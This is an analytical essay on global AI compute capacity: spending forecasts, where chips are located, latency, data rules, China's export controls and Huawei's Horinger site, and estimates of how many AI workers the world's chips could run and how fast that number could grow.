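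Buying too little capacity is also expensive, which gives labs a strong reason to order ahead. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, about half of its total computing bill, and that Anthropic said in its filing that this "costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts.

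As with memory, long contracts help buyers who foresaw their demand get capacity sooner, but make everyone else wait longer. A start-up whose product suddenly becomes popular can't use chips that a rival has reserved until 2033, unless the rival sublets them. Contracts like SpaceXAI's free up chips much sooner, but the owner risks not finding a new tenant and has less reason to build ahead of demand.

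### Why growth needs ever larger budgets

If the world has 50 million H100e at the end of 2026, tripling that every year means adding 100 million in 2027 and 300 million in 2028, so annual purchases of computing power must triple too. Better chips provide only part of that increase. If a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year, budgets must grow 2.3-fold a year (3 / 1.3). Even if it buys 49% more, they must double.

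Hyperscalers' annual spending would have to rise from $777 billion in 2026 to between $6 trillion and $10 trillion in 2029, roughly 6% to 9% of current world output. Epoch AI thinks budgets could keep growing this fast only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

Analysts instead expect spending to level off at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027, according to Vanguard's figures. The table shows the estimated stock of chips that would result, in millions of H100e. The estimates assume that AI chips keep the same share of spending as in 2026, when buyers were on course to add about 30 million H100e, and that nobody retires old chips.

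| End of year | Hyperscalers' spending | Stock if chips improve 30% a year | Stock if chips improve 49% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.8 trillion | 50 | 50 |
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | 105 | 115 |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | 185 | 215 |
| 2029 | $1.1 trillion | 275 | 355 |
| 2030 | $1.2 trillion | 410 | 585 |

Capacity would still grow at least twofold in 2027, but only about 1.5- to 1.6-fold in 2030. A one-off tenfold jump in demand at the end of 2026 would then take 3.7 to 4.6 years to absorb, compared with 2.4 years if capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year.

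These forecasts may well be too low, since analysts raised their estimate for 2026 by half within six months. They also don't allow for a tenfold jump in demand, which would push up rents. At high enough rents, even a half-empty data center pays for itself, so companies would have good reason to raise their budgets, though the extra chips would take years to arrive.

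## Can capacity concentrated in a few countries serve the whole world?

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. All other countries, home to more than three quarters of humanity, have received the remaining 18%. If demand jumps in Brazil, Nigeria or Germany, most of the chips that could meet it are in other countries.

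### Where the chips are

These shares come mainly from customs records. The method works because chipmakers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so almost every chip crosses a border before anyone can use it. The American share is still rising. 何映辰 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* that the United States took 78% of the new computing power in the first half of 2026. China has 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

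In an older Epoch AI dataset, which counts clusters of chips instead of imports, China had 15% in May 2025, and Germany, Japan and France were far behind. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats counts of Chinese clusters as lower bounds because China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

Data centers in general are spread more evenly. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* puts the American share at 45% of the world total. The United States also has about 45% of the world's data center power, based on figures in JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook*. But AI made up only about a quarter of the work in data centers in 2025, and most data centers can't cool the newest racks. A country can therefore have many data centers and very little AI capacity.

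### How much distance matters

A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip between Tokyo and Texas takes about 100 milliseconds. That is only 1% of the ten seconds that the model in Epoch AI's example takes to write its answer. Real cables take detours and network equipment adds delays, but even three times the delay would add only 3% to the ten seconds.

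Distance also adds little to the time an agent takes to finish a job. If an agent on a laptop in Tokyo calls a model in Texas 200 times and each answer takes ten seconds, the job takes more than half an hour, and the round trips add only 20 seconds.

Text also needs very little network capacity. Exponential View's estimate for the whole world, 5 billion tokens per second, comes to 160 gigabits per second at about four bytes per token. A single modern undersea cable can carry more than a thousand times that.

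Distance does matter when a person or machine has to react at once:

- **Voice:** People in conversation usually leave about 200 milliseconds between turns. The trip from Tokyo to Texas and back uses up half of that before the model has done anything.
- **Robot control:** A robot that corrects its movements 100 times a second has 10 milliseconds for each correction. A signal can travel 1,000 kilometers and back in that time, but then the model has no time left to compute.
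- **Vehicles and games:** A car on a highway moves about three meters during a round trip between Tokyo and Texas. Epoch AI names autonomous vehicles and AI-driven video games as possible exceptions to its rule that distance hardly matters.

S&P Global expects robots and autonomous vehicles to move inference closer to users and reduce some of the load on the largest data centers. Some of these systems will carry their own chips, and others will need a data center nearby.

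JLL goes further and argues that inference in general has to be spread out to keep delays short. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, also thinks inference has to stay fairly close to users. He rates it as easier to move than training but harder to move than batch work, which can wait. His ratings are qualitative, though, and neither source gives delay times that would contradict Epoch AI's arithmetic, so I think the arithmetic is the better guide for chatbots and coding agents.

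### Using American chips at night

Midnight in Texas is three in the afternoon in Tokyo, so chips that American users leave idle at night could serve Asia's working day.

Suppose demand in both America and Asia swings between half and one and a half times its daily average, with peaks 12 hours apart. If American demand averages 100 units, the American fleet needs a capacity of 150. Asian users whose demand averages 20 units would need a separate fleet of 30. If they shared the American fleet instead, it would have to grow by only 10, a third of what a separate fleet would need, because Asian demand falls to 10 units when American demand peaks.

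Several things reduce this gain. Europe's peak is much closer to America's, since two in the afternoon in London is eight in the morning in Texas. Providers already use some of the night-time capacity for batch jobs, and labs can use it for experiments. Asia also has too few AI chips to relieve the United States much during the American day.

Sharing also requires that customers be willing, and legally able, to send their data abroad.

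### Data rules and national programs

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, lets companies send personal data outside Europe only under certain conditions. Hospitals, banks and governments often have stricter rules. A provider with plenty of chips in Texas may therefore be unable to serve a hospital in Munich that needs its records processed in Germany.

An American cloud company can solve that problem by putting chips in Germany, but it can't fully satisfy a government that wants its data beyond the reach of American courts. A US law, the CLOUD Act, lets American authorities demand data that American companies store abroad. Cruzes also distinguishes legal control over data from the practical ability to run AI systems. A country may have strict data laws and still lack the power, cooling and network links to process the data at home.

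Some governments are trying to close that gap with public money. The EU has committed $30 billion to AI data centers, according to S&P Global. Epoch AI puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt, so the EU's money would pay for about 0.7 gigawatts. The world's new AI chips need 25 gigawatts in 2026 alone. The program could also attract private investment. JLL expects demand for locally controlled AI clouds to drive some of the growth in Europe and the Middle East.

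The same number of chips can serve fewer people if each country's fleet serves only that country. In the example above, the Asian users would need 30 units of capacity instead of 10, and much of it would stand idle at night. Governments may decide that independence is worth the inefficiency.

### China and the export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese companies have relied on domestic, smuggled, licensed and rented chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, though the figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly a third of China's total, which implies that China had about 2 million H100e, compared with the 1.74 million that OpenAI alone was using at the time.

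China's domestic production can't fill the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Huawei has also put off selling its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Chinese chips are therefore unlikely to relieve a shortage in other countries for some time.

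Beijing, like Washington, is holding back supply, possibly to protect Chinese chipmakers. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could make itself until at least 2028. Yet *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Their combined computing power equals almost a third of all that China had at the end of 2025.

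Chinese customers could rent computing power more easily than they could buy chips. As of May 2026, the US set no limit on how much they could rent through the cloud, even on chips they couldn't buy, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* Cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, so nobody else knows how large this supply was.

That changed on 19 November 2026 with a US rule that requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The US government also moved against smuggling that month (Parekh, *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, 2026). The rule doesn't shrink the world's stock of chips. If a data center in Southeast Asia drops its Chinese customers, it can rent the same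 chips to someone else, so other users may even gain. But the rule makes it much harder to use spare capacity there to meet a jump in Chinese demand.

### What Huawei's flagship site can do

Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centers. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate its capacity from satellite images. They first identified the buildings with enough cooling equipment for AI chips and used that equipment to estimate the buildings' power. To tell which buildings were running, they looked for water vapor above the cooling towers and for the colored ghost images that moving fans leave in satellite photos. They then used Huawei's sales from about four months earlier to work out which chips it was likely to have installed.

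They conclude that Horinger is running about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these equal 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times the 81,000 estimate and about eight times the top of the range.

Slow construction doesn't explain much of this gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports that builders began clearing the land in October 2023 and that the first AI building was running by June 2025. That took 20 months, about as long as at the largest American sites.

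The chips explain more. Horinger gets about 480 H100e from each megawatt, while Nvidia's GB200 gets 1,200. China's abundant electricity lets it tolerate inefficient chips better than most countries can, but it still has to buy more of them and house them in more buildings. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger cost about $79,000 per H100e, roughly twice as much as a typical American site filled with GB200s.

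Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips for inference at another site in Inner Mongolia. If each chip adds as much capacity as Epoch AI expects it to add at Horinger, DeepSeek's order would equal about 78,000 H100e, almost as much as Horinger has now. The new site's schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make, and even part of the site may not open until late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

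### How fast other regions can build

JLL expects the Americas to build faster than the rest of the world through 2030. Its forecast covers all data centers, not only those for AI. Some of the totals in the table are calculated from JLL's growth rates.

| Region | Capacity in 2025 | Capacity in 2030 | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | about 50 GW | about 109 GW | 17% |
| Asia-Pacific | 32 GW | 57 GW | 12% |
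| Europe, Middle East and Africa | about 21 GW | about 34 GW | 10% |

Grid connections are slow in all three regions. JLL puts the average wait at more than four years in the main data center markets, which in Europe usually include London and Amsterdam. Lovely uses the same figure for the United States, so we can't use it to compare waits in European and American cities. But developers in Europe and Asia use on-site gas power less often, so they have fewer ways to get power without waiting for the grid. Ireland and Singapore have also restricted approvals for new data centers, and Ireland now requires some developers to supply their own power.

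Small grids are a more lasting problem. The 30 gigawatts that American AI data centers may need by late 2027 equal about 5% of average power generation in the United States and 2.5% in China. The same load would equal about 25% in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in the United Kingdom. These three countries can host a few very large sites, but they can't match the American buildout without greatly expanding their power supply.

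Countries outside the United States, China and Europe may together overtake Europe in AI computing power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 these countries will have 11% of the world's total, compared with about 5% for Europe and 15% for China. Large projects planned in these countries already add up to almost 24 gigawatts, more than the 21 gigawatts forecast for Europe. Some of those projects may never open, and Epoch AI warns that conflict around the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt investment in the Gulf.

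S&P Global expects the rest of the world to go through the same phases of growth as the United States, two to three years later. It predicts that American growth will be rapid until the early 2030s, slow down in the mid-2030s and speed up again in the early 2040s.

Today's shares allow a rough check on how long the lag is. If those shares stay constant, a region needs ln(*k*) / ln(*g*) years to reach the current American level, which is the same formula as for absorbing a one-off jump. Here *k* is American capacity divided by the region's, and *g* is the 3.3-fold yearly growth since 2022.

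| Region | Share of AI computing power | Lag in total capacity | Lag in capacity per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10% | 1.7 years | 2.8 years |
| All countries except China and the US | 18% | 1.2 years | 3.6 years |

Under the shares assumed for 2031, Europe's total capacity lags by 2.2 years. S&P Global's figure of two to three years is therefore reasonable for some regions, although it refers to data centers of every kind. The lag is also growing, because the United States is taking a larger share of new chips than before.

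A region that lags in capacity waits longer to meet a jump in demand only if its capacity also grows more slowly. If Europe is two years behind America but its capacity grows as fast, it can absorb a tenfold jump in its own demand just as quickly.

### Who would wait longer than the global figure suggests?

The global figure is a fair guide for people who can use foreign data centers. A student in Nairobi and a student in Dallas can use the same chips in Texas, and both benefit when a provider adds more.

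China is the clearest exception. If Nvidia's output grows 2.5-fold a year, as worldwide chip sales have, and Huawei's output falls from 4% to 1% of Nvidia's by 2028, Huawei's output would grow only about 25% a year. At that rate, China's capacity would take about ten years to absorb a one-off tenfold jump in demand, compared with 2.4 years at the world's recent growth rate. This estimate is pessimistic because it leaves out imports and other Chinese chipmakers.

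Better software would greatly narrow the gap. With a threefold software gain each year, the wait would be about 1.7 years in China and 1.1 worldwide. Chinese developers publish many of their methods and can use those that others publish, so I expect them to get most of that gain.

Countries that insist on processing data at home may also wait longer. If their capacity doubles every year, they need 3.3 years to meet a tenfold jump in demand. If they first need a new grid connection, they may wait four years for the first extra building. They can shorten the wait by applying the strictest rules only to their most sensitive data and letting other requests go abroad.

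In poorer countries, price may be a bigger obstacle than law or distance. An engineer who used AI as much as Meta's staff do would spend almost $400 a month on tokens, which is more than the average monthly income in the poorest countries. When providers raise prices to ration scarce chips, users there are likely to be the first to stop using AI and the last to return, even though chips in Texas could process their requests in seconds.

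## How long would it take to run AI workers on the scale of the human workforce?

The largest jump in demand that people seriously discuss would come from AI that could do most office work. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, puts the number of people who do such work at about a billion. If a lab released a model that could do all their jobs, the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 might support anywhere from fewer than two million AI workers to more than a billion, depending mostly on how many tokens each worker needs.

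### Counting workers in tokens

The usual method is a division:

*AI workers* = *tokens the chips can produce in a day* / *tokens one worker needs for a day's work*

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) applied it to GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model. They estimated that OpenAI used about 480,000 H100e for inference, enough for roughly 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, they multiplied ChatGPT's roughly 4 billion daily messages by 4,000 tokens each and added a quarter for other uses, which gave 20 trillion. Their combined estimate was 19 trillion tokens a day.

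The number of tokens per worker is much harder to estimate. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, OpenAI could run 80 million AI workers. But a model may need more tokens than a person to do the same work. On software tasks from METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of work would then take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could run 2.4 to 24 million workers.

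Epoch AI combined the two approaches and estimated 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. These workers could do only the narrow set of tasks GPT-5 could already handle, so the estimate does not mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees.

Some earlier estimates instead divided a company's computing power by that of a human brain, often put at 10¹⁵ operations per second. This method would give OpenAI only about 100,000 workers. Counting tokens is better because it starts from what models use.

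### From 21 million workers to a billion

At medium context length, the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 6 billion output tokens per second, or about 520 trillion a day. That would support about 21 million AI workers if each needed 25 million output tokens a day, which is what Apple's reported $300 limit would buy from Kimi. It would support about 520 million if each needed 1 million a day, the average among Meta's staff.

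If capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, as Epoch AI projected, the lower figure of 21 million would reach a billion in about 3.2 years (ln(1,000/21) / ln(3.4)), or by early 2029. That would take 4.1 years at the 2.6-fold growth in computing power that Epoch AI later measured, and 2.5 years at the 4.6-fold growth in capacity for agents. At 3.4-fold growth, the higher figure would reach a billion in only about six months.

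Both token figures describe how much AI a human employee uses or may use, not how much it would take to do that employee's job. Records of agents working alone are a better guide. Milkweed's *Compute as People* cites a study in which agents used about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens in each eight-hour run. The blog post assumes a steady 100 output tokens per second, or 2.9 million in eight hours. Together with the METR tasks, these figures suggest between half a million and 8 million output tokens per worker per day. At 3 million, the same chips could support about 170 million workers, and that number would reach a billion around the middle of 2027.

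The blog post counts only 6.8 million workers in early 2026. It assumes the world's inference chips produce about 700 million tokens per second, roughly a ninth of the figure used here, partly because each worker gets a faster stream of tokens. It also counts only workers on duty at one time. An AI worker on a 40-hour week uses its share of the chips for about a quarter of the week, and other AI workers could use them the rest of the time.

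A newer estimate uses memory instead of racks. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents at once, or billions of agents on efficient open models. Epoch AI notes that the top of the frontier range exceeds the number of workers in the United States. An agent that runs day and night covers three eight-hour shifts, so the frontier range equals about 100 to 510 million workers. The 21 million in the example would grow to about 240 million by the end of 2027, which is within that range.

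If software improves threefold a year while hardware capacity grows 3.4-fold, the number of AI workers that can be run grows about tenfold a year. It would then rise from 21 million to a billion in 1.7 years, instead of 3.2 with hardware growth alone. If inference costs keep falling at least tenfold a year, Milkweed projects a similar pace, with enough computing for 1% of knowledge workers in 2025, 10% in 2026 and 100% in 2027.

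That works only if developers use the savings to run more workers. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* assumes that until 2028 they will use all the savings to make each worker more capable. It still forecasts 1.4 billion workers by 2030, but its own growth factors, 10 times as many GPUs and 14 times the efficiency, give only about 950 million.

### Context, model size and mistakes

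The table repeats the calculation for all three request sizes, with capacity growing 3.4-fold a year from the end of 2025.

| Tokens in and out per request | Workers at 25 million output tokens a day | Years to a billion | Workers at 1 million output tokens a day | Years to a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 69 million | 2.2 | 1.7 billion | already there |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 21 million | 3.2 | 520 million | 0.5 |
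| 128,000 and 1,000 | 1.7 million | 5.2 | 43 million | 2.6 |

The bottom row is probably too pessimistic, because it ignores the stored results that real agents reuse.

Anything else that multiplies the hardware needed per worker by *x* adds ln(*x*) / ln(3.4) years to the wait. Doubling it adds about seven months, and a tenfold increase adds 1.9 years. If the workers need a model like GPT-5.5, which may take four times as much hardware per token as Kimi, the wait grows by 1.1 years. Reserving half the chips for training and research adds another seven months. Including the other 60% of the world's AI computing power, which the example leaves out, would shorten the wait by up to nine months.

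Mistakes also use up capacity. An agent that succeeds half the time needs an average of two attempts for each finished job, if someone can tell the failures from the successes. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reports that the best success rate on it rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. If failures were random, the average number of attempts per success would have fallen from 6.2 to 2.4 in those four months, the same gain in capacity as nine months of hardware growth.

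But many failures aren't random. A model that doesn't know how to do a project will probably fail at it every time, however many chips it runs on. Success on these tests is also weak evidence that AI can do whole jobs. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks and found their tasks well defined and fairly self-contained. It concluded that even high scores would not mean that AI could do a digital profession from end to end.

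Long jobs are a particular problem because they give an agent more chances to fail. *Agent economics*, a rough model of what agents cost, uses the Oxford researcher Toby Ord's idea of a half-life. If an agent has a 50% chance of getting through eight hours of work without a fatal mistake, it has a 25% chance of getting through 16 hours, and the cost of each success rises exponentially with the length of the job. A job of five eight-hour days would take 32 attempts on average, or 160 days' worth of tokens.

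Checking the work each day reduces that to about ten days' worth, because the agent repeats only the day that went wrong. The number of chips needed for a billion AI workers therefore depends heavily on how easily people or other AI systems can check their work.

### How many copies could run on the first day?

Once a lab finishes training a model, it can use the same chips to run copies of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated in 2024 that those chips could run "millions" of copies. For example, a lab that trains a model with 10²⁶ operations over 100 days has chips that can do about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. If each token takes 600 billion operations and the chips are as efficient at inference as at training, they can produce 1.7 trillion tokens a day, enough for 1.7 million AI workers using 1 million tokens a day each.

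Later forecasts went further. Dean expected that by the end of 2027, a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent AIs, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. This forecast depends on large efficiency gains and chips specialized for inference.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the first highly capable models may run in far fewer copies. A lab can make a model better by training it more or by using more computing on each task. If the improvement comes from using a hundred times as much computing per task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. In the example above, 1.7 million workers would become 17,000. Ord adds that one could also picture the same number of workers, each a hundred times slower.

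A lab might accept that because it could reach a new level of ability sooner. Ord first made the argument in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), where he suggests that a tenfold increase in inference does about as much as a fivefold increase in training. A hundred times as much inference would then do as much as 25 times the training. But each tenfold increase could also make the model up to ten times as expensive to run. The first AI able to do a given job might even cost more than a person, in which case users would have little reason to order more of it.

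Ord has looked for signs of this in real agents. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, he points out that the well-known METR graphs show agents completing longer and longer tasks but leave out what those tasks cost. Longer tasks can be expected to cost more, so he looks at the cost per hour of human work replaced, and finds some evidence that it is rising. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the best models are becoming more expensive to run on benchmarks is consistent with this.

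Ord also argues that it takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that this claim rests on limited data.

So far, AI has been cheaper than people at the tasks it can do. Denain and colleagues put GPT-5's cost for an hour-long debugging task at $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer. The eight-hour runs that Milkweed cites cost about $123 each, compared with about $1,855 for a human expert. But failed runs reduce these savings, and these tasks are not yet the kind of work that would require a billion workers.

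Ord is probably right about the first months after a breakthrough, but the handicap wouldn't last. If improvements in hardware and software together multiplied the number of AI workers the world could run by ten each year, they would offset a hundredfold increase in computing per task in about two years.

A lab may also not want to use all its training chips this way. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* calls it "irregular" to assume that a lab would run millions of copies of an AI researcher on the cluster that trained it. The lab would need many of those chips to test the AI researchers' ideas and train the next model.

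### Can AI workers pay for more chips?

Owners of AI workers could spend the revenue from their work on more chips. The Blackwell chips in the example need about 7 gigawatts. At $9.0 billion per gigawatt per year, they would cost roughly $64 billion a year, or about $3,100 for each of the 21 million workers. If each worker brought in $10,000 a year, revenue would be more than three times the cost of the hardware. The margin would shrink as the number of AI workers grew, because competition would push the price of their work down toward the cost of running them.

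*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, describes this feedback in equations. Investment in chips and research increases the available computing power. Using more of it for training lets AI do more kinds of tasks, and using more for inference puts more AI workers on each task. This raises output, some of which pays for more chips. An imaginary planner divides the money so that people can consume as much as possible over time, with later consumption counting for less.

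GATE represents bottlenecks as a rising price. If the planner adds chips at a yearly rate of *x* times the existing stock, the spending required is proportional to

((1 + *ax*)^χ − 1) / (*a*χ)

where *a* and χ set how steeply the price rises, and Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2. With *a* = 1 and χ = 3, chosen here only as an illustration, adding chips at twice the existing stock per year instead of once costs 3.7 times as much. Adding them at ten times the stock costs 190 times as much.

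In GATE, new chips start work as soon as the planner pays for them, however high the price. Epoch AI notes that a fab takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to build, but uses this only to justify a steeply rising price. In reality, no amount of money can open a new fab in the year someone orders it, so the model responds too quickly to a sudden boom. Epoch AI acknowledges that GATE doesn't fully capture limits on electricity, chip manufacturing and infrastructure. The model could still underestimate growth overall, because it leaves out how AI might advance research in other fields.

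A simpler calculation shows how much delays in getting chips slow growth. Suppose AI workers earn enough for capacity to grow tenfold a year if new chips arrived immediately. If the chips instead arrive τ years after the workers earn the money, capacity grows at a continuous annual rate λ, where λ = ln(10) × e^(−λτ).

| Delay | Yearly growth in capacity |
|---|---|
| None | 10-fold |
| 6 months | 3.5-fold |
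| 1 year | 2.5-fold |
| 2 years | 1.9-fold |
| 3 years | 1.7-fold |

With a two-year delay, this feedback alone would produce slower growth than the industry already achieves. The industry can grow faster because investors pay for chips before AI has earned the money, so today's earnings mainly lead investors to order more. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calculates that if AI labs' revenue keeps tripling every year, it will exceed hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, which could justify spending similar sums on the largest models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue grew faster than that in 2026.

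Revenue also depends on how quickly employers find uses for AI workers. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, expects there could be hundreds of millions of AI systems with traits such as stable goals and a personality by the early 2030s. He thinks demand for them will limit their number more than computing power will. His central forecast consists mostly of companions and assistants, so it is only a loose guide to office work. But if employers take several years to reorganize around AI, many of the chips will arrive before employers need them.

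### Could AI shorten the lead times?

Shiller doubts that even AI as capable as people would quickly remove the limits set by infrastructure and supply chains. The blog post, however, cites a 60-fold speedup in timing analysis, one step of chip design, and predicts that AI will cut the time between chip generations from two or three years to 12–18 months.

Speeding up one step of chip design can save no more than the time that step takes. If timing analysis takes one month of a 30-month design, making it 60 times faster still leaves about 29 months. If AI halved the whole cycle and each generation brought the same improvement, the computing power of a given area of chip would grow about 1.8-fold a year instead of 1.35-fold. That is optimistic, because part of each improvement comes from new manufacturing processes, which faster design wouldn't speed up.

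AI could help sooner by improving existing data centers. The blog post forecasts that AI will raise their utilization from 50% to 80% and cut the total power a site draws from 1.3 to 1.1 times what its computers use. Together, these changes would let the same power supply support about 1.9 times as much work, which is equal to six months of growth at 3.4-fold a year. However, some of the idle capacity is a reserve for busy hours, so the full gain requires work that can wait until night.

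AI could also prepare permit applications and carry out a utility's grid studies much faster, but officials would still have to approve them and crews would still have to install the transformers. The blog post suggests that AI could direct robots to build off-grid power plants and data centers within months. Yet it also lists the two to ten years needed to build a power plant among the limits that AI can't overcome.

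AI could probably help a new chip factory most after the building is finished, when engineers are looking for the causes of faulty chips. Wei allows one to two years for reaching full output. If AI halved that time, a new factory would take two and a half to four years instead of three to five.
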